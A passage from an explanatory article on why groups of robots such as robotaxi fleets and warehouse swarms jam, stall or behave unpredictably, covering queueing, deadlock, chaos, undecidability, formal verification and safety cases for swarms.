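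Waymo also declined at first to give California's regulators the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Outsiders therefore had difficulty telling whether the problem was a short queue with a few badly placed cars or a very long queue.

The head of the city's emergency department told the March hearing that staff made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and were once kept on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo later attributed the slow answers to the same surge.

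### Management or design

Two days after the blackout, Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, described the incident to Fortune as an "operational management failure", because the company could not handle so many cars needing help at once. He said it did not look like a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars started having trouble, and he asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

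Waymo paused the service that evening. Its representatives told the hearing that they had not stopped sooner because they wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because the utility's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. Both reasons are understandable, but the company was relying on a forecast it did not control. A pause also takes time to work, because cars already in the area still have to find parking or return to a depot.

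In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars before others could move. That is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Smith also speculates that companies may have poor methods for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone.

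Suppose a quarter of the answers in the invented fleet go to cars that cannot move because another robotaxi is in front of them. The assistants still give 20 answers a minute, but only 15 cars drive off, so the queue grows by 25 a minute and reaches 250 after ten minutes. Answering the cars at the front of each jam first would avoid wasting those answers, without extra staff.

Smith offers two other possible explanations. Mobile networks may have failed, leaving cars unable to reach an assistant, or the cars may have rejected the advice they received. Waymo blames the backlog, which makes these less likely as the main cause, but they could have contributed. Waymo attorney Allison Drutchas spoke about the incident at a federal safety forum, and Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026) mentions that the outage knocked out cellular networks.

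Koopman and Smith are probably both right, although Koopman's distinction between the cars' software and the company's management is less clear-cut than it sounds. Waymo had designed the cars to ask for confirmation, and its remedy was to change that rule. Drutchas said the extra check had been counterproductive and that a car should sometimes proceed even without a reply. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo's Chinmay Jain said at the hearing that the company could now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so cars would not need to ask for confirmation at dark traffic lights. Waymo has also set up a system for deciding which problems to deal with first.

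A time limit on waiting would keep the queue short. If each car in the invented fleet went ahead after two minutes without an answer, no more than 80 cars could be waiting at once, because cars join the queue at 40 a minute. But some cars would then cross junctions without a check that might have caught a mistake. Whether the limit would be safer depends on how often the assistants correct the car, which the companies have not made public.

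Smith has a more basic objection to stopping as a default. A "minimal risk condition" is the state that an automated car should reach when it cannot continue its trip, and Smith wants the industry standard to set a minimum for what counts as one. A car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably should not qualify. Stopping lowers the speed of any crash, but it moves some of the risk to other people, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance.

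Waymo acted earlier in at least one later emergency. When heavy rain flooded San Francisco streets in November 2026, the company had tracked the storm, reduced its fleet in advance and paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in an incident register. One car still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down elsewhere. Waymo's response was roughly what Koopman recommended, and it seems to have left far fewer cars in the way, although a forecast flood is an easier test than a sudden blackout.

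Crowds can also strand a fleet. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display near the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. A car with a flat battery can't move even when the traffic clears, so a robotaxi that was delayed by other cars can end up blocking them.

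### When many cars stop for one reason

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis belonging to the Chinese technology company Baidu halted in Wuhan. Police cited a system failure, which points to a common-cause failure, in which many robots fail together because they share a component or service, not because they interact.

A hundred cars are too many to have stopped by coincidence. If 500 cars each had a one in 1,000 chance of breaking down in a given hour, independently of the rest, one would break down every two hours on average, and 100 breaking down in the same hour would be practically impossible. But the number alone is not enough to tell whether the cars shared a fault or stopped one another in a chain, since San Francisco had even more stops.

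One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a car would have stopped if it had been the only robotaxi in the city. In Austin, a lone Cybercab would have driven down the street. In San Francisco, a lone Waymo might still have asked for help at a dark junction, but 70 assistants would have been free to respond. A lone car would also stop if it needed a central server to drive and that server went down.

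Timing and location also help identify the cause. Cars that lose a shared service should stop at nearly the same moment, wherever they are. In a jam, cars stop one after another and near each other. In an overloaded queue, waits get longer as requests pile up.

"System failure" could mean a faulty software update, a broken server or a lost network connection, among other causes, so the term does not identify which component failed in Wuhan. The remedy depends on the cause. A company can limit the damage from a bad update by installing it on a few cars first, and can guard against a lost connection by making sure each car can pull over without one, but extra remote staff would not help in either case.

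A single incident can also involve both kinds of failure. In the San Francisco blackout, the loss of power was the shared cause, and the cars made the disruption worse by competing for help and blocking one another. In Wuhan, any car that stopped in a traffic lane could have held up working cars behind it.

### How warehouse planners keep robots moving

Warehouse operators have an advantage over robotaxi companies because they control the floor and usually every robot on it. A common method is to divide the floor into cells that each fit one robot, and have a central planner keep a timetable of which robot will occupy which cell at each moment. A new route must not put two robots in the same cell at the same time, or make two robots in neighbouring cells swap places, because they would have to drive through each other.

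Suppose two robots are at opposite ends of a single-lane aisle ten cells long, and each needs to reach the other end. Each robot moves one cell a second. If both enter at once, they meet in the middle after five seconds. One then has to reverse for five seconds, let the other out, and start again, and it reaches the far end about 20 seconds after it first set off. If the planner makes that robot wait outside for ten seconds instead, it also arrives after about 20 seconds.

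The planner saves no time here, but it avoids the risk that a third robot will follow the second into the aisle and block its way back. Dowling's Cybercab was stuck in this position. To prevent this, a planner can reserve the whole aisle for one direction at a time, or let a robot set off only when the other end has a free place for it to stop out of the way. Permanent one-way aisles are simpler but make some trips longer.

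Robots still stall, drop things and run late, so the planner also needs a way to clear a deadlock. It can list which robot is waiting for which and look for a loop. When it finds one, it picks a robot with a free cell nearby, moves that robot there and replans the remaining routes. The same list can help a supervisor understand why a particular robot waited.

Better coordination can save a large fleet a lot of time. In July 2025, Amazon announced that it had deployed its millionth robot and that DeepFleet, a new AI model that directs the robots around its warehouses, would improve their travel time by 10%. This is the company's own figure for overall traffic, so it does not measure how often deadlocks occur or how quickly the system clears them.

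Central planning reduces the risk of one kind of jam but makes every robot depend on the planner. This creates some risk of a common-cause failure, because all the robots may stop at once if the planner fails.

### What shared rules and messages could fix

Robotaxi companies have no common planner, and 凤凰网's report attributes the October standoff to their cars having no way to negotiate who goes first. Human drivers settle this with a glance or a wave. Robotaxis could instead follow a right-of-way rule that every company adopts, or exchange radio messages.

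A right-of-way rule only works if it always allows some vehicle to go. Many American drivers learn that when cars reach a four-way stop together, each should yield to the one on its right. With two cars at neighbouring entrances, this determines who goes first, but when four arrive at once, every car has another on its right and none may go. Giving each car a different number and always letting the lower number go first prevents this loop of waiting, because one car always has the lowest number.

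On a narrow street, the lower-ranked car also needs room to back up. Dowling's Cybercab had one Waymo blocking it in front and another behind, so it could not have reversed until the second Waymo moved. A useful rule would therefore have to cover lines of cars as well as pairs, perhaps by having the side with fewer vehicles back up.

Messages between cars would help most with livelock. If the Cybercab in the October video could have signalled that it was reversing to let the Waymo through, and the Waymo could have confirmed that it would go, neither would have had to predict the other's next move from its motion. Messages could also let a blocked car identify which car in front needs help first, which would address part of Smith's complaint.

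Robots in the same fleet can still block one another. In December 2025, a video showed three Waymos blocking a San Francisco street. *Waymo Vehicle 'Standoff' in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* (Zhou, 2025) reports that one car had slightly collided with another that was apparently pulling out of a driveway, and both had stopped in the path of a third. The cars had one owner and presumably ran much the same software. But a car may have good reason to stay where it is after a collision, and a right-of-way rule does not change that.

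A message would not have kept the Waymo in Dowling's standoff out of the wrong lane either. Cyclists, delivery vans and most human drivers would not send messages, so every car would still need to cope without messages. Some obstacles have nothing to do with other robots. Zoox cars in Las Vegas got stuck in an area blocked by police activity, and Axios reports that the problem took about ten minutes to resolve, even with remote assistants helping.

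In a blackout like San Francisco's, messages between cars would not increase the number of remote assistants available to answer requests. Waymo can now notify its whole fleet of an outage, which should reduce the number of requests but also makes the cars depend on another shared service. If the company sent the wrong instruction, or the mobile network failed before the right one arrived, many cars could make the same mistake at once.

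## Why group behaviour is hard to predict

Waymo knew the rule its cars followed at dark traffic lights, but that did not prevent the long queue for remote help in December 2025. People often blame such failures on complexity, a word that covers several problems. A group may have too many possible states to check. It may take an extremely long time to settle, or respond strongly to tiny differences. Some questions about groups have no general method of solution. Forecasters may also not know enough about the streets, the crowds or other companies' robots. Faster computers and better data help with only some of these problems.

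### Too many combinations

Suppose each of 20 robots can be in one of eight internal states, such as waiting, loading or reversing. The group then has 8^20 possible combinations, or about 10^18. A computer that checked a million of them every second would need about 36,000 years. If each robot can also be in any of 100 cells on the floor, it has 800 combinations of state and cell, and the group has about 10^58.

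Each extra robot multiplies the number of internal combinations by eight, so a computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about three more robots in the same time. More data would not help, because everything in this example is already known.

Treating equivalent combinations as one helps more. If the robots are interchangeable, only the number in each state matters, such as how many are waiting, and not which ones. Twenty robots with eight possible states each have only 888,030 distinct sets of counts, which the same computer could check in under a second. But if each robot can also be in any of 100 cells, about 6 × 10^39 remain.

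These numbers matter to someone who wants a guarantee about every possible run. A single run of 20 robots is easy to simulate, though, and for weakly emergent behaviour simulation is often the best forecast available.

The way engineers model a group can also greatly change the size of the model. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (Schupp, Leofante and colleagues, 2022) examines robots that each have a clock and flash a light when it reaches a limit. Every flash moves the other robots' clocks forward by a fixed percentage, and eventually all the robots flash together. For eight robots, the most direct model had 58,728 possible transitions between states, while a tidier one had 1,032.

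After further improvements, the researchers' program took under four minutes to prove that 280 robots would synchronise. But this proof assumed exact starting times for all the clocks. When each starting time was uncertain by 1% of a cycle, the program could not finish the proof for even three robots in the one minute allowed. It had to consider separately whether each clock would reach its limit just before or just after another robot's flash, which produced thousands of cases.

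### Groups that take too long to settle

A single run can also be too long to follow to the end. Chazelle (2009), in *The Convergence of Bird Flocking*, studied a standard mathematical model in which each bird repeatedly adjusts its velocity towards those of its neighbours:

vᵢ(t+1) = vᵢ(t) + cᵢ Σⱼ (vⱼ(t) − vᵢ(t))

Here vᵢ is the velocity of bird i, the sum covers all birds within a fixed distance of it, and cᵢ sets how strongly those birds influence it. Chazelle asked how many steps the birds take to stop gaining and losing neighbours.

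In the worst case, the number of steps a model flock of birds takes to settle is a tower of exponentials, whose first levels are 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. The next level is 2^65,536, which has nearly 20,000 digits. Chazelle proved that some starting arrangements do take this long. In his proof, each doubling of the number of birds adds a level to the tower.

The delay comes from flocks that fly on almost parallel courses and so take a long time to meet. When two flocks merge, their velocities average out. The merged flock's course can then be even closer to parallel with the next flock's, so the next meeting takes exponentially longer.

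The model assumes unlimited empty space, exact arithmetic and mutual influence, so that if one bird responds to another, the second also responds to the first. Its birds do not avoid collisions or get tired. Chazelle notes that the bounds do not describe physical birds. The same caution applies to robots, because a warehouse robot would reach a wall or run out of battery long before the later levels of the tower mattered.

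The birds' directions also become essentially fixed much sooner than their sets of neighbours do. Chazelle's limit for this is only exponential, which is still enormous. *Quick Relaxation in Collective Motion* (Chazelle and Karntikoon, 2022) gives a much lower limit for some groups, using a slightly different rule for when birds become neighbours. It proves that the time to settle grows no faster than a power of the number of birds, provided that the number of separate flocks stays below a fixed number. For a single flock with a fixed minimum strength of influence, doubling the number of birds multiplies the upper limit by roughly 64. The paper also gives a similar limit for robots that arrange themselves into a polygon, even with random communication errors.

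The flocking result therefore means that engineers cannot count on being able to run every group until it settles. Faster computers and better measurements would not help when the settling time is a tower of exponentials. But an operator who needs to know what a fleet will do in the next hour does not need to know its final state.

### Learning that overshoots

Robots that learn from delays can keep changing their behaviour indefinitely. For example, a large fleet of delivery robots might choose between two corridors, shifting each day towards the one that was faster the day before. If they all react strongly, they crowd into that corridor and the other becomes faster, so they shift back the next day.

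Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, analysed this kind of overshooting. If x is the share of users on the first route, the share in the next round is:

x′ = x / (x + (1 − x) e^(a(x − b)))

Here, b is the share of users on the first route at which both routes are equally slow, and a combines the amount of traffic with how strongly users react to delays. If the two routes are equally good, b is 0.5. Suppose 60% of users start on the first route. When a is 5, that share changes to 48%, then 51%, and soon settles at 50%. When a is 10, it changes to 36%, 70%, 24% and 81%, and eventually alternates between about 15% and 85%.

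The balance becomes unstable when a exceeds 2/(b(1 − b)), which is 8 for equal routes. If the routes are unequal, enough traffic produces chaos. The researchers proved this in the technical sense that paths from any two starting shares in some infinite set repeatedly come very close together and then separate again. Other starting shares may lead to a regular cycle.

Small errors in measuring the starting point of a chaotic system can grow quickly. A faster computer does not reduce those errors, and better data has limited value. If an error doubles with every round, measuring the starting point a thousand times as precisely extends the forecast by only about ten rounds.

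The basic model assumes that a huge number of users know the delays on both routes, that they all update at the same moment and at the same fixed rate, and that delays rise in proportion to traffic. The researchers extended their results to more routes, other formulas for delay, users who differ, and large but finite groups. These results don't show that an ordinary robot fleet will be chaotic, because the model does not cover robots with fixed controllers or a central planner, and fleets that react weakly enough stay below the threshold. Staggered updates should also help. If a random tenth of the robots revised their choices each day, the same arithmetic suggests that the threshold would be about ten times as high.

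### Questions with no general answer

A company that sells robots in any quantity would like a guarantee about their behaviour that holds for five robots, 50 or 5,000. No program can correctly determine in every case whether such a guarantee holds. Computer scientists call problems like this undecidable. The best-known example is whether a given computer program will ever stop.

The behaviour of a group of robots can be hard to predict because a large enough group can act as a computer. Suppose that each robot in a row stores one symbol and passes instructions to its neighbours. Five robots have limited memory, but there is no limit if the group can be any size. Asking whether a group of some size will ever reach a particular state, such as a collision, can then amount to asking whether a program will ever stop, which no method can determine for every program.

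Restricting the robots and the property to be checked can make it possible to verify groups of any size. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, assume identical robots with a finite number of states. Each robot acts either alone or in a step that all of them take together. The property must concern a fixed number of robots, and it must not refer to "the next step", because such references make it possible to count the robots, which makes the problem undecidable again. Under these conditions, the result for a group with as many robots as the property mentions also holds for every larger group.

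In one example, each robot moves along its own track with a slightly inaccurate sensor and has to stop in a target zone. One property to check is that a robot that has stopped knows that every other robot is in the zone. Because this property concerns two robots at a time, the program could check just two and get an answer that holds for any number. That took under 0.1 seconds, while a direct check of 90 robots had not finished after an hour. The time saved is impressive, but robots on separate tracks barely affect one another, so this example is far easier to check than robots sharing a street.

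In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) studied the alpha algorithm, a controller that involves more interaction between robots and is meant to keep a swarm together. A robot that loses contact with the others turns back, and when it regains contact, it turns left or right at random. They modelled the robots on a five-by-five grid whose edges wrap round, and asked whether every robot would keep regaining contact for ever.

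A group of three robots might fail to regain contact, although two robots always did. In the failing case, two robots head east and the third heads west. The third loses contact and turns round, but it never catches up because all three are now travelling east at the same speed. The program also proved that three was a cutoff, a size beyond which the answer no longer changes, so the algorithm fails for every larger group too. An engineer who had tested only pairs would have wrongly concluded that the algorithm worked for larger groups. Not every swarm has a cutoff, and the program may never finish searching for one.

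Verification can also be undecidable when the size of the environment is unlimited. *Verification of Asynchronous Mobile-Robots in Partially-Known Environments* (Rubin, Zuleger and colleagues) proves this for a fixed number of robots on a line of any length, even if they can only sense which robots share their position. The problem becomes decidable if there is a limit on how often the robots take turns to move. For robots on a ring of any size, *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring* (Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues, 2017) shows that safety is decidable when the robots move in step but generally undecidable when they do not. Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues also proved undecidability for systems that agents may join or leave while the system is running, as robotaxis do when they go to recharge.

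More computing power or data cannot make an undecidable problem decidable. But undecidability rules out only a single method that works for every case, so people can still prove things about particular groups. For example, the formula for the radius of the robots' ring works for any number of robots. An operator with exactly 40 robots can also limit the question to a group of that size. That question is decidable if each robot has finitely many states, although there may be too many combinations to check in practice.

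### What forecasters do not know

All these limits would remain even if engineers had a perfect description of the robots and their surroundings, which they never do. The reality gap is the difference between how robots behave in simulation and in the physical world. In the ring experiments, seven real robots failed to maintain a ring that the simulation had predicted would hold, so the simulation overestimated the largest stable group by at least one robot. This comparison involved only one type of robot and one controller, so the gap could be much larger or smaller in other systems.

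A mathematical proof can have the same weakness. Schupp and colleagues point out that many methods for checking swarms leave out the robots' physical motion, which may be crucial to what emerges. The 2015 check of the alpha algorithm, for example, did not include collision avoidance. Engineers can make a model more accurate by measuring wheel slip or sensor delays and adding them to it, but running the same model on a faster computer would not correct its errors.

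People are harder to measure because they change their behaviour. When a crowd trapped dozens of Waymos after the July fireworks, its effect depended on where thousands of people decided to walk and drive. People may also adapt to the robots. If drivers learn that robotaxis always brake for them, more drivers may cut in, and records from before that change will understate how often this happens.

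Group behaviour is even harder to predict when the group includes other companies' robots, because outsiders cannot see their controllers. Two controllers that have behaved identically in every encounter so far can still behave differently in the next one.

Software updates make past observations less useful. Suppose one company's cars meet a rival's 300 times without a standoff. If the meetings are independent, the company can be 95% confident that the true standoff rate is below about 1% per meeting. If the rival changes its software every month and the cars meet 300 times a month, the company may never show a much lower rate, because the older meetings involved different software. Small updates might leave most of the old evidence valid, but the company would need the rival to tell it what had changed.

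### Do large groups average out?

Large groups are often easier to predict than small ones because individual differences cancel out. Suppose a delivery takes ten minutes on average, with a standard deviation of three minutes. If the robots' delivery times are independent, the average for N robots has a standard deviation of 3/√N minutes, which is 1.5 minutes for four robots and 0.3 minutes for 100. A manager can then forecast a large fleet's average quite accurately without knowing which robots will be late.

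Averaging works best for many similar robots that affect one another only weakly. Even a modest shared influence limits its benefit. If the delays of any two robots have a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because they use the same lift, the standard deviation of the average delay for 100 robots is about 0.99 minutes, compared with 0.3 if the delays were uncorrelated. With 10,000 robots it is still about 0.95. A blackout is a more extreme shared influence because it makes many cars need help at once, however differently they behave on a normal day.

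Averages are also poor guides near a tipping point, where a small change in conditions produces a large change in behaviour. In the simplest textbook queue, with random arrivals and a single assistant, an average of nine cars are waiting or getting help when the assistant is busy 90% of the time. At 95% the average is 19, and at 99% it is 99. An error of a few per cent in forecast demand can therefore make the predicted number of cars wrong by a factor of five or more. Ronald and Sipper mention a similar case. Software that shares work among web servers performs well until heavy demand makes its performance collapse.

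A few robots can cause trouble even in a large fleet. In the San Francisco blackout, the worst known delay to an ambulance involved very few cars, and an accurate forecast of the average waiting time would not have shown which junction they would block. Other groups, such as the ring of robots, are so small that adding one robot can change the outcome.

Even an exactly correct average can mislead. In the two-route model, Chotibut and colleagues proved that the long-run average share on each route always equals the balanced share, whether the traffic settles, alternates or becomes chaotic. With equal routes and a = 10, a forecast of an even split would match the average but be wrong in almost every round. The total delay would be about 50% higher than with a steady even split, and would approach double the steady-split delay as traffic increased.

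## What models, formal checks and safety cases can establish before deployment

The coarsest models of a robot group calculate only averages, which take little computation but can mislead even when correct. A rate equation, for example, tracks how many robots are searching, carrying or avoiding a collision, but not which robots they are or where. Finer methods restore some of that detail, but usually cover fewer robots or a narrower question.

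### How crowding limits the number of working robots

Suppose N robots search a floor for objects. A searching robot meets others at a rate of a for each robot in the group, or aN in total, and each meeting costs it an average time t while it steers clear. If N_s robots are searching and N_a are avoiding one another, searchers become avoiders at the rate aN·N_s, and avoiders go back to searching at the rate N_a/t. Once the numbers are steady, the two rates are equal:

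a N N_s = N_a / t

Every robot is doing one or the other, so N_a = N − N_s, and therefore:

N_s = N / (1 + a t N)

If a·t is 0.1, a value invented for illustration, five robots in a group of ten are searching, and about nine in a group of 100. Buying the extra 90 robots would therefore add about four searchers. The number searching can never exceed 1/(a·t), which is ten here.

Engineers can measure a and t in a few short runs, which makes the formula attractive. But it assumes that a robot loses no extra time if it meets a second robot while still avoiding the first. If each meeting restarts the clock instead, a robot is searching only when it has met nobody for the last t seconds. For random meetings, the chance of that is e^(−atN), which gives:

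N_s = N e^(−a t N)

With the same a·t, the number of robots searching now peaks at 3.7 when there are ten robots and falls almost to zero when there are 100. For two robots, the formulas give 1.67 and 1.64, so a trial with two robots could not show which assumption was right.

The roboticists Lerman and Galstyan published a fuller model of this interference in 2002, in which robots also carry what they find to a home location. This model also has a best group size, beyond which the group collects less, and it agreed well with their simulations. Crowding can also matter in very small groups. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, simulated five robots fetching items in a cloakroom and found that they were avoiding obstacles more often than working. For the first formula to give that result, a·t must be above 0.2. This probably overestimates meetings between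 robots, because the cloakroom robots were also avoiding walls.

### Putting the robots on a map

A rate equation cannot show that a crowd will form at a particular door. To do that, a model has to include position. Jin and colleagues describe their swarm as a density, ρ, that varies from place to place, with a separate density for each phase of the job, such as exploring or carrying:

∂ρ_σ/∂t = −∇·(u_σ ρ_σ) + ∇·(D_σ ∇ρ_σ) + R_σ(ρ)

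The left side is how fast the density of robots in phase σ changes at a given point. The first term on the right covers directed travel at velocity u, for example towards food. The second covers spreading from crowded places to emptier ones, with D setting its strength. The third covers robots switching phase, and its gains and losses cancel across phases so that no robots appear or vanish. When the equation is summed over the whole floor, the travel and spreading terms also cancel, because they only move robots around, and this leaves a rate equation.

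The model also helps to produce the behaviour it describes. Each robot's velocity is a directed velocity plus a push away from crowding, v = u − (D/ρ)∇ρ, and a neural network chooses the settings. Training penalises the network when the group's density or a robot's movement departs from the equations. An engineer can then check D to see why the robots bunch up. With D at zero, simulated robots crowded around places such as the nest. With D at 0.12, they spread out much more, which suits exploration but can break up a formation or a chain of robots relaying messages.

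To measure accuracy, Jin and colleagues compared the robots' actual density with a reference density calculated from the learned settings. They plotted the squared difference over time and described it as bounded in all three tasks, with temporary rises when robots changed phase or failed. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because a bounded error can still be too large for a given purpose, such as keeping a doorway clear. The reference density also assumes that the robots have nearly settled, so part of the rise at each phase change may come from the reference and not from the swarm.

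Density describes a small group of robots poorly, and Jin and colleagues warn that their estimates become less reliable for very small, sparse or fragmented swarms. They also describe their robot-failure tests as representative, not as a worst-case guarantee.

### Writing down what the group must do

In their review *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) say that testing and simulation are not enough to show that an autonomous robot is correct. They recommend formal methods, which use mathematics to specify and check a system. The first step is to state the requirement precisely, because "the swarm stays together" is too vague for a computer to check.

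Temporal logic adds time to ordinary logic. The symbol □ means "now and always", and ◇ means "now or at some later time". Used together, □◇ means that something keeps happening again and again, and ◇□ means that it eventually becomes true for good. The first people to specify a robot swarm in a formal logic were probably Winfield, Sa and colleagues (2005), in *On formal specification of emergent behaviours in swarm robotic systems*. They used the alpha algorithm, in which a robot that loses contact with the others turns back, and wrote down two properties they hoped would emerge:

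□◇ (every robot is in contact with another robot)

◇□ (every robot is in contact with at least k others)

The second formula does not guarantee that the swarm stays together. If k is two, twelve robots could split into four groups of three, drift a kilometre apart and still satisfy it. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the alpha algorithm can split a swarm in this way. Even a rigorous proof of the formula would therefore not establish what the engineers wanted. A stricter formula would require a chain of contacts between every two robots.

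The robots also need a specification. For each one, Winfield and colleagues list the moves it may make (safety) and what it must do in each situation (liveness). Both are necessary because a robot could satisfy the safety rules by never moving. The swarm's specification combines the individual ones, with one robot acting at a time in any order. To keep this manageable, they put the robots on a grid, allow only four headings and leave out collision avoidance.

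### Checking every path

A model checker is a program that explores every path through such a model. If a path breaks the requirement, the program returns it as a counterexample. In *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Dixon, Winfield and colleagues recommend then working out whether the algorithm is at fault or the model is too crude, correcting whichever it is, and running the check again.

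The alpha algorithm's failure with three robots depended on all of them moving at exactly the same speed. Real robots rarely match speeds so closely, so a straggler might catch up or fall further behind. An engineer could reasonably treat the failure as a flaw in the algorithm or as a reason to model speed more carefully.

The main obstacle is again the number of combinations. Schupp and colleagues note that in one line of work by Dixon and others, which gave every robot its own probabilistic model, checking was feasible only for fewer than four robots.

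In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, Konur, Dixon and Fisher modelled 500 robots by counting how many were in each state instead of modelling each robot separately. The robots search for food, grab it, carry it to a nest and rest. At every step, equations calculate how many robots should move from one state to another, rounded to whole robots. The inputs include the chance of finding food, the time each activity takes and the energy gained or used. Each food item gives the swarm 250 units of energy, while a robot uses 50 units per step when searching and two when resting.

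They gave this model to PRISM, a model checker that handles probabilities, and asked how likely the swarm was to have at least its starting energy at all times from 2,000 seconds until the end of the run at 10,000 seconds:

P=? [ (t < 2000 or E ≥ E₀) U t = 10000 ]

Here, E is the swarm's energy, E₀ is its starting energy, and U means "until". PRISM returned 0.59 for swarms of 100 to 500 robots, with probabilities of finding food ranging from 0 to 1.

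The 0.59 seems to be closer to the share of settings in which a swarm does well than to the chance that a particular swarm will keep a positive energy balance. The counters move by expected numbers, so chance plays little part once the settings are fixed. In simulations of 100 robots, the swarm gained energy when the chance of finding food was above 0.5 and lost it when the chance was below 0.5. A swarm at a site with little food is likely to do much worse.

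They also modelled a version where food gradually runs out. The swarm's energy started at 2 million units and, with probability one, never fell below 1.9 million for any swarm size from 100 to 500. This result is easier to use because an operator could rely on it without knowing how likely each setting was, provided that the model was accurate.

Konur and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out collision avoidance, which is a serious omission for 500 robots. Even if a·t were as low as 0.01, only 83 of them would be searching at any time, according to the first crowding formula.

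Statistical model checking simulates many random runs and estimates how often the requirement holds, rather than exploring every path. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Ant-Based Positionless Swarming*, Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt used it alongside exhaustive checking for flying robots that search for a target with rules based on foraging ants. The amount of computation depends mostly on the precision required. With 10,000 independent runs, the estimate is usually within one percentage point of the true value. If none of those runs breaks the requirement, an engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of runs would, but cannot conclude that none would.

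### Adding continuous motion

Grids and counters leave out everything that varies smoothly, such as speed or battery charge. A hybrid automaton includes both smooth changes and sudden jumps. It has a set of modes, differential equations for how quantities change within each mode, and jumps between modes that occur under stated conditions and may reset some quantities. The flashing robots that Schupp and colleagues studied are a simple case, because each robot's clock runs steadily and then jumps when it reaches its limit or another robot flashes.

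The program generally can't calculate exactly which states the group can reach, so it calculates a region that contains all of them and some that the group can't reach. If all the dangerous states lie outside the region, the modelled group is safe. If any lie inside, the group may be unsafe, or the region may just be too large.

Suppose one clock starts at zero and another starts halfway through its cycle. When the second reaches its limit, the first must be exactly halfway. A program that tracks the clocks separately may only narrow the first to somewhere between zero and halfway, so it has to check that whole range, and the unnecessary cases multiply with each flash. Schupp and colleagues fixed this by adding elapsed time to each robot's model and matching the times, which helped make their proof for 280 robots possible.

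Uncertain starting times remained a problem, and weak coupling between the robots made it worse. For two robots with starting times uncertain by 3% of a cycle, the program examined 54 cases when each robot's flash advanced the other's clock by 30%, but 13,918 when the advance was 10%. The model included only the robots' clocks, not their positions, so it could not cover a robot that misses a flash because another robot is in the way.

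### Four views of a cloakroom

Every method leaves something out, so Abeywickrama and colleagues at the University of Bristol applied several to the same swarm and compared the results. Their robots are meant to run a public cloakroom at events. The tests covered one part of that job, in which five robots look for three loaded carriers and take them to a delivery area. The robots move by random walk on a floor measuring 3.7 by 3.7 metres.

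One requirement concerns a fire exit in a corner. No robot may ever enter the red zone in front of it, which measures 85 by 185 centimetres, and only one robot at a time may enter the surrounding amber zone. The team tested this requirement in a simple simulation, a detailed simulation with realistic physics, and a room with physical robots. Each run lasted 200 seconds. They also built PRISM models from the data of both simulations.

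| Test | Runs | Time with a robot in the red zone |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | 1,000 | 14 seconds |
| Detailed simulation | 10 | 46 seconds |
| Physical robots | 5 | 73 seconds |

All the methods show that the swarm breaks the rule, which is strong evidence because one robot in the red zone is enough to break it. The severity of the violation varies widely between methods. The physical robots spent about five times as long in the red zone as the simple simulation predicted. More than one robot was in the amber zone for 44 seconds in the physical tests, compared with 11 seconds in the detailed simulation.

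Several differences could have contributed. The simple simulation assumed that robots always recognise objects correctly, and it removed carriers once they had been delivered, whereas the detailed simulation left them on the floor. The robots' controllers also differed somewhat between the simple simulation and the other tests. Five physical runs are few for robots that move at random, and the tracking cameras sometimes lost a robot, for instance underneath a carrier, for up to 22.8 seconds. The 73 seconds is therefore approximate, but only a very large error would bring it down to 14.

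The direction of the disagreement matters for other requirements. If the robots in a simple simulation had stayed out of the zone for 200 seconds, the same reality gap could have hidden a real violation. Agreement between methods is therefore stronger evidence of a problem than of safety.

The PRISM models are also less independent of the simulations than they look, because the team built them from averaged simulation data. Even an exhaustive check of the models covers only what the simulations had already produced, so it could not have revealed a kind of jam that never occurred in them. Checking the models still gave the team a specific counterexample, with a robot in the red zone at step 11, and let them use the same data to investigate about 55 different questions.

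Comparing the methods improved the design too. The large share of time spent on avoidance suggested a risk of livelock, which the team plans to reduce with random time limits. The people doing the formal checks also noticed that the simple simulation had no separate state for dropping off a carrier before searching for another, so the designers added one.

### Building a safety case

Test results do not by themselves show that a swarm is safe enough to use. Someone has to say which hazards matter, what level of risk is acceptable and why the tests are relevant. A safety case is a structured argument that does this by linking each safety claim to its evidence. Existing robot standards mostly deal with individual machines, so Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, proposed a process for swarms, adapted from guidance on machine learning. It has six stages, and engineers return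 to earlier ones when they find a problem:

1. **Scope.** Engineers describe the swarm and its surroundings, identify hazards and set safety requirements for the group as a whole.
2. **Safety requirements.** They turn these into measurable limits and check that the limits make sense.
3. **Data.** They decide which faults and environments the tests must include, and what to measure.
4. **Emergent behaviour.** They design a controller for the individual robots and test whether the group does its job.
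5. **Verification.** They check each safety requirement by a suitable method and log the results.
6. **Deployment.** They put the controller on the real system, test it where they can shut down the whole swarm, and record where its behaviour differs from earlier tests.

Each stage also adds its part of the argument, so a reviewer can trace a claim about the finished swarm back to a particular test.

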